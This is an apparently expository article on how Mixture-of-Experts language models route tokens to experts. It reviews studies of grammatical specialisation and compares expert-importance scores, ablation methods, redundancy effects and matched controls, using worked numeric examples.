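Antoine and colleagues ran 5,000 random English sentences (116,379 tokens) through each of six models and labeled every token with the part of speech of its word. For each part of speech and each layer, they identified the k experts that handled the most tokens of that type, where k is again the number of experts selected per token, and calculated the share of that type's routing that went to them. A score of 100% for verbs would mean that the same k experts processed every verb. The table gives averages over all layers.

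| Model | Even share | All parts of speech | Punctuation | Determiners | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 25% | 52% | 66% | 52% | 45% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 50% | 63% | 55% | 43% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12.5% | 48% | 64% | 52% | 43% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 49% | 65% | 55% | 39% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 9.4% | 44% | 62% | 43% | 34% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 6.7% | 39% | 57% | 44% | 29% |

In OLMoE, the eight leading experts for punctuation each processed an average of 65% of all punctuation tokens, compared with the 12.5% expected if all experts were used equally. Punctuation had the highest score in all six models.

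The even share is a lenient baseline. Some experts receive many tokens of every kind, so they would lead even for a random sample of tokens. The paper avoids this problem with another measure, KL divergence, which compares the mix of parts of speech that an expert receives with the mix in the whole text. It is zero when the two are identical and would be about 2.3 (in natural logarithms) for an expert that received only punctuation. The most specialised expert in each layer averaged 1.9 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.5 in OLMoE, but only 0.4 in Mixtral. The least specialised averaged 0.04 in OLMoE, so its mix was almost the same as that of the whole text.

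It is harder to tell whether the routers respond to grammar or to particular words. "The" is always a determiner, so a router that recognised individual words would appear to recognise parts of speech. Antoine and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a token's part of speech from its expert path, and its accuracy ranged from 75% (OLMoE) to 89% (Phi-3.5-MoE). A rule that assigns each word its most common part of speech is right 91% of the time. The classifier was not given the words, but a path that identifies the word would be enough to reach these scores. In three models, removing the first layers' routing data reduced the classifier's accuracy more than removing the last layers' data. This is also consistent with word recognition, because a hidden state in the first layers still mostly reflects the word itself. Words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, could help distinguish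 the two explanations, but the study doesn't analyse them separately.

Lists of an expert's most common tokens are weaker evidence. *Self-Routing* (2026) lists the 20 tokens that each expert received most often in 4.5 million tokens of web text, and finds stable groups of punctuation and function words from the middle layers on. But such lists favour common words whatever the expert does. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and "enzyme" 0.001%, an expert that receives 1% of the occurrences of "the" and every occurrence of "enzyme" will still process "the" 50 times as often. An expert can also do grammatical work without receiving grammatical tokens, like the one that Herbst and colleagues labelled as closing LaTeX brackets.

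Even where a preference is real, the division of labour is not strict. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that test items for grammar and syntax favoured certain experts in its bilingual model, but no category of language was confined to a single expert.

### The standing committee

*The Illusion of Specialization* looks for groups of experts that a model uses for every subject. It tests OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and merges the exam's 57 subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. It defines a layer's "standing committee" in four steps.

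1. For each domain, they averaged the weight that the router gave to each expert, recording it only at the last token of each question.
2. They ranked the experts in each domain and kept those that were among the top k in more than 80% of domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
3. They calculated each remaining expert's average rank across the domains, and how much that rank varied.
4. They kept the experts that offered the best trade-offs, meaning that no other candidate had both a better average rank and a steadier one.

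The committees had between one and five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 selectable experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. OLMoE's committees received less, between 14.5% and 44%. Frequent selection was not enough to make an expert a committee member, since some experts ranked in the top k in all nine domains but had too little weight to qualify.

To compare domains, the researchers took the top k experts for each and calculated the Jaccard similarity, the number of experts that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The similarity averaged 0.87 in all three models. For sets of eight, this is equivalent to an overlap of between seven and eight experts. Two random sets of eight from OLMoE's 64 experts would share one on average, a similarity of about 0.07.

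Recording only the last token probably accounts for much of this overlap. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way in every subject, such as with a cue for the answer, and a router must give similar scores to similar hidden states. The paper's measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, supports this explanation. It is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when a single expert receives everything. If a router sent every last token to the same k of N experts with equal weights, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N.

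| Model | Gini coefficient in the study | 1 − k/N |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The measured values are close to what they would be if the same experts were selected for every question. The paper suggests that larger pools of experts make a few experts more dominant, but repeating the same selection would also produce the increase across the three models. Siddiky and colleagues counted all the tokens of a prompt and found that OLMoE's routing was much more evenly spread.

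The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages, which don't share an exam format. They again found small committees, with one to four members and between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. But only eight of the 28 committee members in the 14 layers reported for web text had been on the same layer's committee for MMLU. About one would be expected by chance, so some experts do persist across very different texts, but most of the committee for exam questions was not a committee for language in general. Membership also depended on k, the number of experts the router selects. When the researchers reduced k from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

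### What the committee is said to do

According to *The Illusion of Specialization*, the committees handle reasoning and syntax, while other experts supply specialised knowledge. The evidence is a case study of tokens in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. "The", "a" and "in" repeatedly activated overlapping sets of committee members, as did "which", "what", "suppose" and question marks. Chemical symbols, biomedical names and financial terms rarely activated a stable set of experts.

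The method favours this result because it counted a token as linked to an expert only if the token activated that expert in at least three domains. "The" occurs often in all nine domains, but few biomedical names appear in even three, so most technical terms would not meet this requirement even if one expert handled every instance. An expert that receives "suppose" is also not necessarily a "reasoning controller", as the paper calls it.

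The masking experiment provides stronger evidence that committee members matter. The researchers suppressed the routing weights of one layer's committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, rescaled the remaining weights and tested the model on MMLU questions. They repeated this for 11 layers, and the table shows five of them.

| Masked layer | Committee members | Their share of routing weight | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
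|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 3 | 52.0% | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 5% | 58% | 37% |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6% | 3% | 59% | 38% |

Masking just one of more than 1,600 selectable experts, in layer 10, cut correct answers from 39% to 9%. The cause is uncertain given the pattern of results. The damage did not follow the committee's size or weight, since masking four experts with 70.5% of the weight in layer 19 did slightly less harm than masking one with 22.1% in layer 21. The share of unanswered questions was also nearly constant, between 33% and 38% in all 11 layers.

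With layer 26 masked, the model was right on about 5% of the questions it answered, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Lost knowledge alone would not produce a score below chance. The masked model may have written malformed answers that were scored as wrong, or the masking procedure may disrupt the model regardless of which experts it removes.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the committee with random experts or with non-members that activate about as often. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that committee members matter more than other experts. The researchers also scored exam answers, not grammar, so the results don't show whether the model could still form sentences.

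### Word frequency or grammatical role

Function words are both grammatical and very common, so a router might group them for either reason. Training updates the representations of common words more often, which could set them apart regardless of grammar. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested this possibility in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*.

They built a small model designed to be easy to interpret and trained it on Wikipedia text. It has 76–84 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 experts. Each expert has a single neuron, so it responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds one direction to the output. The router represents tokens and experts as vectors in the same 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose vectors are closest in direction to the token's.

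The test used three groups of tokens: function words (24.7% of the text), the 50 most common content words, such as "time", "city" and "Australian" (2.5%), and rare content words (38.4%). The common content words should lie near the function words if the router sorts by frequency, or near the other content words if it sorts by grammatical role.

Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the two groupings by their silhouette scores. For a token whose average distance is a to its own group and b to the nearest other group, the score is

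s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The grammatical grouping scored higher in all eight layers, and its lead tended to grow with depth. This result is clearer than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, early layers separate words by frequency and only deeper layers separate them by syntax.

They also matched 15 function words with 15 content words of similar frequency. In each pair, the more common word occurred less than twice as often as the other. The two kinds were still separate in every layer, with silhouette scores between 0.18 and 0.46, so word frequency alone can't explain this router's behaviour. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, though, and function words also have less concrete meanings and appear in more varied contexts than content words. The router could be responding to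 either of these differences rather than to grammar.

In the same study, the number of grammar experts depends heavily on the threshold used to define them. Between 30% and 40% of the experts in each layer were "grammar-enriched", meaning their odds of receiving a function word were at least 1.5 times the usual. Function words made up 24.7% of the text, so an expert qualified if they were about a third of its tokens. "Grammar specialists" needed ten times the usual odds, or roughly three-quarters function words. The first layer had 77 of these among its 1,024 experts. The most extreme received over 98% function words and had recognisable themes, such as pronouns ("her", "she", "our") or conjunctions ("or", "and", "but"). One received the rarer words "both" and "each" along with the very common "were" and "are", which again suggests that the words are not grouped by frequency.

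However, Ternovtsii and Bilak distinguish grammar experts from some other experts that handle common words. They describe about 12% of all experts as "garbage collectors" that absorb frequent tokens and tokenizer leftovers. One of these, in the first layer, promotes "the", "of", "and", commas and full stops. An experimenter who looked only at tokens might label it syntactic.

These findings may not extend to large models. An expert with one neuron has much less room for several functions than an OLMoE expert with 1,024, and Ternovtsii and Bilak make no claim about larger experts or models with billions of parameters.

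### Whether grammar depends on these experts

An expert is syntax-associated if it receives many function words, and syntax-relevant if ablating it damages the model's grammar. The part-of-speech scores, the committee's token study and the matched pairs all concern association, so their results would be the same even if an expert's output had no effect on the model's predictions.

Ternovtsii and Bilak intervened mostly on experts for meanings such as time and place. They also removed the highest-weighted expert from one layer at a time. Removing it from the first layer, which had many grammar specialists, changed the model's predictions most on average. They did not report whether the removed experts were grammar specialists or whether the sentences became less grammatical. In a separate test, they blocked an expert for connectives such as "moreover" and "indeed", and the probability of such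 words fell by only 0.4%. The router rarely selected that expert for the test prompts, so the result is little evidence of what the expert does when selected. Steering the router towards an expert for auxiliary verbs raised their probability by 14%, so the expert can promote these words, but the model may not need it to use them correctly.

None of these studies therefore identifies a syntax-relevant expert. The masking results come closest to showing dependence, but they measure the ability to answer exam questions. A direct test would ablate a syntax-associated expert and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after a phrase such as "The keys to the house". It would repeat this for other experts with similar activation frequencies, and measure factual recall to see whether ablation impairs grammar more than other abilities. The same measurements could show whether experts ranked as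 relevant to refusal also contribute to grammar.

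## How is an expert's importance scored, and what does each score miss?

Ablation measures importance directly, but ablating every expert takes a long time. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it means running the same text through the model 6,144 times, once for each expert. Researchers therefore often rank experts by scores they can calculate for all of them in one or two passes over a sample of text. Most of these scores come from work on pruning, which permanently deletes experts to save memory. A Mixture-of-Experts model uses only a few experts per token but has to keep all of them loaded, so developers want to know which ones they can delete.

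### Counts, weights and output sizes

Four common scores use only three quantities, all from inside the layer: how often the router selects the expert, the routing weight gᵢ(x), and the norm (length) of the expert's output, ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. In the formulas below, Nᵢ is the number of tokens in the sample for which the router selects expert i, and every sum is over those tokens.

Activation frequency is Nᵢ divided by the number of tokens in the sample. Some papers divide by the total number of selections instead, which makes every value k times smaller but leaves the ranking unchanged. Both versions count every selection equally, regardless of the expert's routing weight or output.

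Muzio, Sun and He (2024), in *SEER-MoE*, pointed out that a count does not show whether an expert won its place narrowly or easily. They proposed a "soft count", which adds up routing weights:

SEER = Σ gᵢ(x).

The original version of the score adds up the router's probability for an expert over all tokens, including those the router sends only to other experts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, sum only over the tokens that the expert processes. An expert that has a probability of 0.1 on each of 1,000 tokens but is never selected scores 100 by the original formula and zero by the later one. Neither version includes the expert's output.

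How much routing weights change the ranking depends on the model. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) selected the top quarter of each layer's experts once by selection count and once by summed routing weight. The two sets shared about 99% of their members in OLMoE, 96% in a Qwen model and 78% in a DeepSeek model. A large difference can arise when the router often selects an expert but gives it a low weight.

The expert activation norm, or EAN, uses the output and leaves out the weight:

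EAN = Σ ‖Eᵢ(x)‖.

*Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes EAN among 16 ways to choose experts for deletion. EAN overstates the importance of experts whose large outputs receive small weights. An output of length 10 with a weight of 0.05 adds a vector of length 0.5 to the layer's update, while an output of length 2 with a weight of 0.5 adds one of length 1. EAN counts them as 10 and 2. SEER can make the opposite mistake, because an expert with a large routing weight may have a small output, as *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) notes.

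Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, multiplied the two quantities and took the average over the tokens that the expert processes:

REAP = (1 / Nᵢ) · Σ gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖.

REAP averages over the expert's own tokens to protect specialists, which the router rarely selects but which add a lot when it does. As a result, the score doesn't measure how often the router selects an expert. An expert that adds a vector of length 1 at one token in a million has the same score as one that does so at every token.

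A hypothetical layer shows how far the scores can disagree. It selects one expert per token and does not rescale the routing weights. Over 1,000 tokens, the router chooses expert A 500 times, B 300 times, C 150 times and D 50 times. For simplicity, each expert's routing weight and output norm stay the same every time it is chosen.

| Expert | Times chosen | Routing weight | Output norm | SEER | EAN | REAP |
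|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.3 | 1 | 150 | 500 | 0.3 |
| B | 300 | 0.6 | 1 | 180 | 300 | 0.6 |
| C | 150 | 0.5 | 4 | 75 | 600 | 2.0 |
| D | 50 | 0.5 | 3 | 25 | 150 | 1.5 |

Expert A ranks first by frequency, B by SEER, and C by both EAN and REAP. D ranks last by every score except REAP, where it ranks second.

### One formula for the four scores

Liu and colleagues showed that these scores belong to one family. They began with the change in a layer's output when an expert disappears. If nothing replaces the expert, the output at each of its tokens changes by gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), and adding up the lengths of these changes gives Σ gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. This total has three ingredients: how many tokens the sum covers, the routing weight and the output norm. The general formula has a setting for each of them:

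Sᵢ(b, α, β) = (1 / Nᵢ^b) · Σ gᵢ(x)^α · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖^β.

Setting b to 0 gives a total over all the expert's tokens, and setting it to 1 gives an average per token. Setting α to 0 removes the routing weight, and setting β to 0 removes the output norm.

| Score | b | α | β | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 | Routing weight and output norm |
| SEER | 0 | 1 | 0 | Output norm |
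| EAN | 0 | 0 | 1 | Routing weight |
| REAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | Number of tokens |

With settings of 0, 1 and 1, the formula reduces to the total that Liu and colleagues started from, which equals REAP multiplied by Nᵢ. In the invented layer, this total is 150 for A, 180 for B, 300 for C and 75 for D. D is last again because its larger effect per token does not make up for its rare use.

The choice between a total and an average also affects how much a ranking depends on the sample. Liu and colleagues ranked the experts of four models separately on web text, code and mathematics, then checked how much the rankings agreed on the lowest-ranked experts. Using averages instead of totals improved agreement more than any other change to the formula. Removing the routing weights also helped. But Jaiswal and colleagues found that usage frequency in Mixtral did not depend strongly on the sample. This may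 be because Mixtral has eight experts per layer, while the other four models have 64 or 128 and so can have more experts that are used often on only one kind of text.

A ranking that stays the same across samples is not necessarily more accurate. A researcher who wants to know which experts matter for code may need a score that is specific to code. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping frequency and routing weights when the aim is to preserve one ability and the sample matches it.

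The scores in this family all use the length of an expert's output and ignore its direction. *TENP* (2026) adds a term for direction, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the expert's input and its output. The term is 0 if the output points the same way as the input, 1 if the two are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It is still a weak indicator of whether the new direction affects the model's prediction, because an expert can add a long vector at right angles to its input that no later component uses.

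### Sensitivity to router weights

Gradients take the rest of the model into account. The gradient of the loss with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. Siddiky and colleagues calculated it for the router's learned vector for each expert, wᵢ, which has d entries:

Gᵢ = (1 / d) · Σₘ |∂L / ∂wᵢₘ|,

where L is the average loss over the tokens of a prompt and m runs over the entries of wᵢ. The calculation needs a backward pass through the model for each prompt, so it costs more than counting selections.

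The algebra of the router shows what this score responds to. Changing wᵢ changes the expert's score, and a small increase in the score of a selected expert moves the layer's output y in the direction

gᵢ(x) · (Eᵢ(x) − y).

The gradient is therefore large when the expert has a substantial weight, its output differs from the layer's combined output, and the prediction is sensitive to that difference. If only two experts are selected and their outputs are identical, the gradient is zero for both, because shifting weight between them doesn't change the layer's output. EAN and REAP would still score both highly if their outputs had large norms.

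A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss the effect of ablating an expert, which is a large change. Suppose the loss at a token is 2(g − 0.5)² plus a constant, where g is the expert's routing weight. When g is 0.5, the slope is zero, so the token adds nothing to the gradient score. But reducing g from 0.5 to zero raises the loss by 0.5 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token by about 40%.

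Opposite effects can also cancel. Siddiky and colleagues took absolute values to prevent this, but only after averaging the loss over a whole prompt. If a higher routing weight would help at one token and hurt equally at another, and the two tokens have similar hidden states, the expert's score can still be close to zero. They also calculated the loss on the prompt alone, so the score measures sensitivity in predicting the words of a request. They state that it does not directly measure refusal.

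Other papers use similar names for different quantities. Jaiswal and colleagues calculated gradients for the weights inside each expert. Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, trained the model briefly on new text and recorded how much the length of each router vector changed:

s = | ‖wᵢ after‖ − ‖wᵢ before‖ |.

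This score shows which experts the extra training affected, but it misses changes in a vector's direction. A vector that turns from (3, 4) to (4, 3) still has length 5 and scores zero, although the router may now send that expert different tokens.

### Loss change under ablation

An ablation replaces these indirect measures with the effect itself. For expert i at token t, Engmann and colleagues define importance as

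ΔLᵢ(t) = Lₜ(without expert i) − Lₜ,

where Lₜ is the loss on the next token. They set the expert's output to zero and leave the rest of the layer unchanged, so the layer's output changes by exactly gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x). The average length of that change over the expert's tokens is its REAP score. REAP therefore measures the size of the disturbance, and ΔL measures its effect on the prediction after all later layers have processed it.

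Suppose that a researcher ablates each expert in the invented layer separately and finds these losses:

| Expert | Times chosen | Extra loss per use (nats) | Total extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.01 | 5 |
| B | 300 | 0.02 | 6 |
| C | 150 | 0.02 | 3 |
| D | 50 | 0.60 | 30 |

Expert D matters most, although the router chooses it least often. Ablating D raises the total loss by more than twice as much as the other three ablations combined, and it nearly halves the probability of the right token each time the router would have chosen D. The router chooses A ten times as often as D, but ablating A raises the total loss by only a sixth as much. Ablating C raises it the least, even though C has the largest output and the highest REAP score.

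A's average doesn't show how the increase in loss is spread across tokens. An average increase of 0.01 nats per use when A is removed could mean that every token becomes slightly harder to predict. It could also mean that the loss stays the same on 480 of A's 500 tokens and rises by 0.25 nats on each of the other 20. The total increase is 5 nats in both cases. In the second case, the predicted probability of each of those 20 tokens falls by about 22%. If they have something in common, such as being chemical symbols, A has a second function that a researcher can find only by looking at individual tokens, not from A's frequency or average loss.

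Real losses can be just as uneven. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight selected experts in OLMoE's last layer, at 500 positions in Wikipedia text. The average loss rose by 0.431 nats, but the median rise was below 0.02. At the worst 5% of positions, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, enough to cut the probability of the right token to about a fourteenth of its original value.

Measuring one token at a time can also miss an expert's effect on later predictions. An expert may store information at one token that attention carries to another ten places later. If a researcher ablates the expert at a single token and checks only the next prediction, that effect doesn't appear. Ablating the expert throughout a text captures the effect, but then the researcher can't tell which use of the expert caused it.

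### Comparing two kinds of text

To find the experts behind a particular ability, researchers often compare how active each expert is on two kinds of text. The usual contrastive score is the difference between the two activation rates, which favours experts that are active on all kinds of text. Suppose the router chooses expert P for 40% of the tokens in legal text and 30% of other tokens, and expert Q for 9% and 1%. P scores higher, with a difference of 10 percentage points against 8 for Q, even though the router chooses Q nine times as often in legal text as elsewhere and P only about 1.3 times as often.

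| Expert | Legal text | Other text | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| Q | 9% | 1% | 8 points | 9 |

P ranks higher by the difference in activation frequency, and Q ranks higher by the ratio. Q looks more like a legal expert, while P might just handle prepositions, which are slightly more common in legal text. A small change in style can shift a grammar expert's activation frequency by more percentage points than a specialist's frequency ever reaches.

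The share of each expert's tokens that are legal also depends on the base rate, which is the share of legal text in the sample. If legal text makes up a tenth of all tokens, 13% of the tokens sent to P are legal, compared with half of those sent to Q. If it makes up half, the figures rise to 57% and 90%. A researcher who studies a balanced sample may therefore label P a mainly legal expert, although most of the tokens it processes in ordinary use are not legal.

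Ratios are unreliable for rare experts. An expert that the router chooses three times in 100,000 legal tokens and once in 100,000 others has a ratio of 3, which could easily be chance. For a similar reason, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) required an expert to have both a large enough difference score and a minimum average score on the kind of text it favoured, so a gap between two tiny values did not count. The result of such a rule depends on the minimum chosen. A minimum of 10% would keep P and reject Q.

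Neither the difference nor the ratio shows that the model needs the expert for legal text. *What Gets Activated* (2026) separates "domain" experts, which are active in a subject, from "driver" experts, which affect performance when researchers perturb them. Safety-associated experts differ from safety-relevant ones in the same way. A contrastive score comes closer to measuring what the model needs if it uses ablation losses instead of frequencies, comparing how much removing the expert raises the loss on legal text and on other text.

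### Three ways to remove an expert

Even an ablation result depends on what replaces the expert. In the four-expert layer described earlier, with router scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and two experts per token, Mixtral's method gives the selected experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is 0.73·E₁ + 0.27·E₂. A researcher can remove expert 2 in three main ways.

**Setting expert 2's output to zero** leaves 0.73·E₁. This shows what expert 2 contributes at this token, with the rest of the layer unchanged. But if expert 2 adds roughly the same vector at every token, later layers may rely on that constant. Part of the damage then comes from removing the constant rather than from losing information about the token.

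**Substituting an average** avoids this problem. The researcher records the expert's outputs over many tokens and uses their mean in place of E₂. If the expert outputs (3, 1) for half of its tokens and (3, −1) for the other half, the mean is (3, 0). Zeroing removes a vector of length 3.2, while substituting the mean changes the output by a vector of length 1, the part that differs between tokens. The substitution therefore tests whether the model depends on that difference. An expert with a constant output has no importance by this test, even if the model would fail without the constant. MoNE, one of the scores that Liu and colleagues list, applies the same idea to pruning by multiplying an expert's average routing weight by the variance of its outputs. The result also depends on which tokens are averaged, since a mean over legal text may preserve information that a mean over general text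 would remove.

**Blocking its selection** lets another expert step in. The router passes over expert 2 and selects expert 3, and the softmax gives new weights of 0.82 and 0.18. The output becomes 0.82·E₁ + 0.18·E₃, which differs from the original by

0.27·E₂ − 0.18·E₃ − 0.09·E₁.

Liu and colleagues split this change into the lost contribution, 0.27·E₂, and the effects of rerouting, which make up the rest. If expert 3 produces the same output as expert 2, the change shrinks to 0.09·(E₂ − E₁), and blocking does little harm even though zeroing might do a lot. If expert 3 adds something unsuitable, blocking can do more harm than zeroing. Lasby and colleagues call the effect of replacing one expert with another the "substitution error" and regard it as the larger part of the damage. They call the effect of reweighting the remaining experts the "renormalization error".

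Blocking an expert is the closest test to pruning it, because it shows whether the remaining model works well without it. Blocking also affects the experts that remain. Jaiswal and colleagues found that deleting experts from Mixtral's router shifted much of the work onto a few of the others.

The masking experiment in *The Illusion of Specialization* used an intermediate method, rescaling the remaining weights. In the example layer, this would give expert 1 a weight of 1 if no other expert replaced the masked one.

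Scores that take little compute ignore rerouting. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues ranked experts on half a million tokens of web text, both by the full change in the layer's output after blocking an expert and by the simple total, Σ gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. They then compared which experts each ranking would prune. In four models, the two lists usually overlapped by about 95% or more, and never by less than roughly 85%. The simple total is thus a good substitute for the exact change in a layer's output. But both scores measure only the size of that change, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts the effect on the loss.

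### How redundancy hides importance

If two experts have the same function, ablating either one may barely raise the loss. Suppose experts E and F can both process dates. When E is ablated, the router sends its dates to F, and the loss rises by only 0.01 nats per date. Ablating F has the same small effect because the router sends its dates to E. Ablating both raises the loss by 0.80 nats per date. Tests that ablate one expert at a time would place E and F at the bottom of the ranking, and a developer who pruned the lowest-ranked experts would remove both, along with the model's ability to handle dates.

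A small rise in loss after ablating one expert can therefore mean either that the expert does nothing useful or that other experts can make up for its absence. Removing experts in groups helps distinguish these cases. Engmann and colleagues tested five of OLMoE's first ten layers by removing up to seven of the eight selected experts from one layer at a time. The average loss never rose by more than 0.083 nats. At most tokens, these layers therefore have far more capacity than the prediction requires, so ablating any one expert in them will usually look harmless. Other layers may also compensate, since every ablation changes the hidden states that later layers receive and can change which experts their routers select.

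An expert's importance also changes as other experts are removed. Jaiswal and colleagues compared two ways of pruning half of Mixtral's experts. One method chose all the experts to remove from a single set of scores, while the other removed one expert per layer, recalculated the scores and repeated. The two methods selected substantially different experts. In the example with dates, recalculating the scores after removing E would show that F had become indispensable.

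Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, extended REAP to pairs of experts. Suppose that two experts each add a vector of length 1 at 100 tokens. If they work on different tokens, removing both causes a total squared change of 200. If they work on the same tokens and their vectors point the same way, the change has length 2 at each token, and the total is 400. Scoring the experts separately gives 200 in both cases. The pair score captures the difference by averaging

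gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ · ‖Eⱼ(x)‖

over the tokens for which the router selects both experts. In the model GLM-4.5-Air, the pair scores were on average a third as large as the corresponding scores for single experts, so they are too large to neglect.

This approach captures joint contributions but not every kind of backup. It uses only the lengths of the outputs, so it treats two outputs that cancel each other as if they reinforced each other. If the router never selects E and F for the same token, their pair score contains no information, even though each is the other's replacement. Finding such pairs requires blocking one expert and observing which one the router selects instead.

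### Matched controls

As with the masked committees, the damage from ablating highly ranked experts is hard to interpret without a control ablation, which removes other experts. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike in the ways that affect general damage.

Removing more experts usually does more harm, and the layer they are removed from also matters. Engmann and colleagues found that removing the selected expert with the highest routing weight raised the average loss by 0.009 nats in OLMoE's first layer and by 0.082 in its last. Removing a single expert also changed the layer's output about 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first. A ranking that merely favoured late layers would therefore seem to identify important experts if the controls came from throughout the model.

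Activation frequency determines how many tokens an ablation affects. If the ranked experts process 20% of tokens and the controls process 5%, ablating the ranked experts may do more damage because it disturbs the model four times as often. Output norm determines the size of each disturbance. Removing an expert that adds a vector of length 4 may disrupt the model more than removing one that adds a vector of length 0.5, whatever information the vectors carry. Matching the controls to the ranked experts on both measures makes it more likely that any remaining difference in damage reflects what the experts compute.

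It is difficult to match comparison experts on every property at once. In their study of refusal, Siddiky and colleagues made separate comparisons that matched the number of experts, their share of the routing, or the exact number in each layer. The layer-matched comparison did not match routing share, and none of the comparisons matched output norm. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so a frequently used expert with a large output may have no close match. Models with 128 experts per layer have more candidates for comparison.

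Researchers also need to draw several random control groups and report the spread of results as well as the average. Jaiswal and colleagues removed Mixtral's experts one at a time and found that a few removals caused abrupt damage while others had a negligible effect. The result for any single random group therefore depends partly on whether it happens to include one of those few experts.

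## Does activation frequency predict what is lost when an expert is removed?

For each token, OLMoE's router selects eight experts per layer. It selects some of these experts for many tokens and others for few. If activation frequency measured importance, ablating the most often selected of the eight should usually hurt the prediction more than ablating the least often selected. Engmann and colleagues tested this in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

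They first calculated four statistics for every expert over a collection of Wikipedia text: activation frequency, average output norm, average routing weight when selected, and standard deviation of activations. They then chose five layers of each model, from the first Mixture-of-Experts layer to the last, and sampled 200 token positions for each combination of statistic and layer. At each position they took four steps.

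1. They ranked the experts that the router had selected for that token by the statistic.
2. They set the highest-ranked expert's output to zero and recorded the change in loss on the next token.
3. They restored that expert and did the same to the lowest-ranked one.
4. They subtracted the second change from the first.

Four statistics, five layers and three models give 60 combinations, or cells. The researchers summarised the 200 differences in each cell by Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A d of zero means that the higher-ranked expert mattered no more, on average, than the lower-ranked one. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 59% of positions.

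No statistic passed in any of the 60 cells. To pass, a cell needed a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by the 20 tests per model) on a paired t-test and agreement from a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values. As a control, the researchers ranked the experts by their routing weights at that token. The control passed in one of its 15 cells, OLMoE's last layer, with a d of 0.231. The table compares the control with activation frequency.

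| Model | Ranking | First layer tested | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Frequency | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| OLMoE | Weight at this token | −0.11 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Frequency | −0.13 | +0.01 | +0.11 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Weight at this token | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Frequency | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
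| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Weight at this token | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.10 |

Engmann and colleagues take the control's success as proof that 200 positions were enough to find an effect, but the control did only slightly better than the strongest of the failed tests. The highest of the 60 cells, for the standard deviation of activations in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, had a d of 0.222 and passed the t-test. Engmann and colleagues rejected it because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The successful control had a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.019, which is above its own corrected threshold of 0.01. The two results therefore pass together at the usual Wilcoxon threshold of 0.05 and fail together at the corrected one. The test was also too strict to find modest effects reliably. With 200 positions and a threshold of 0.0025, it would detect a true d of 0.15 only about a fifth of the time.

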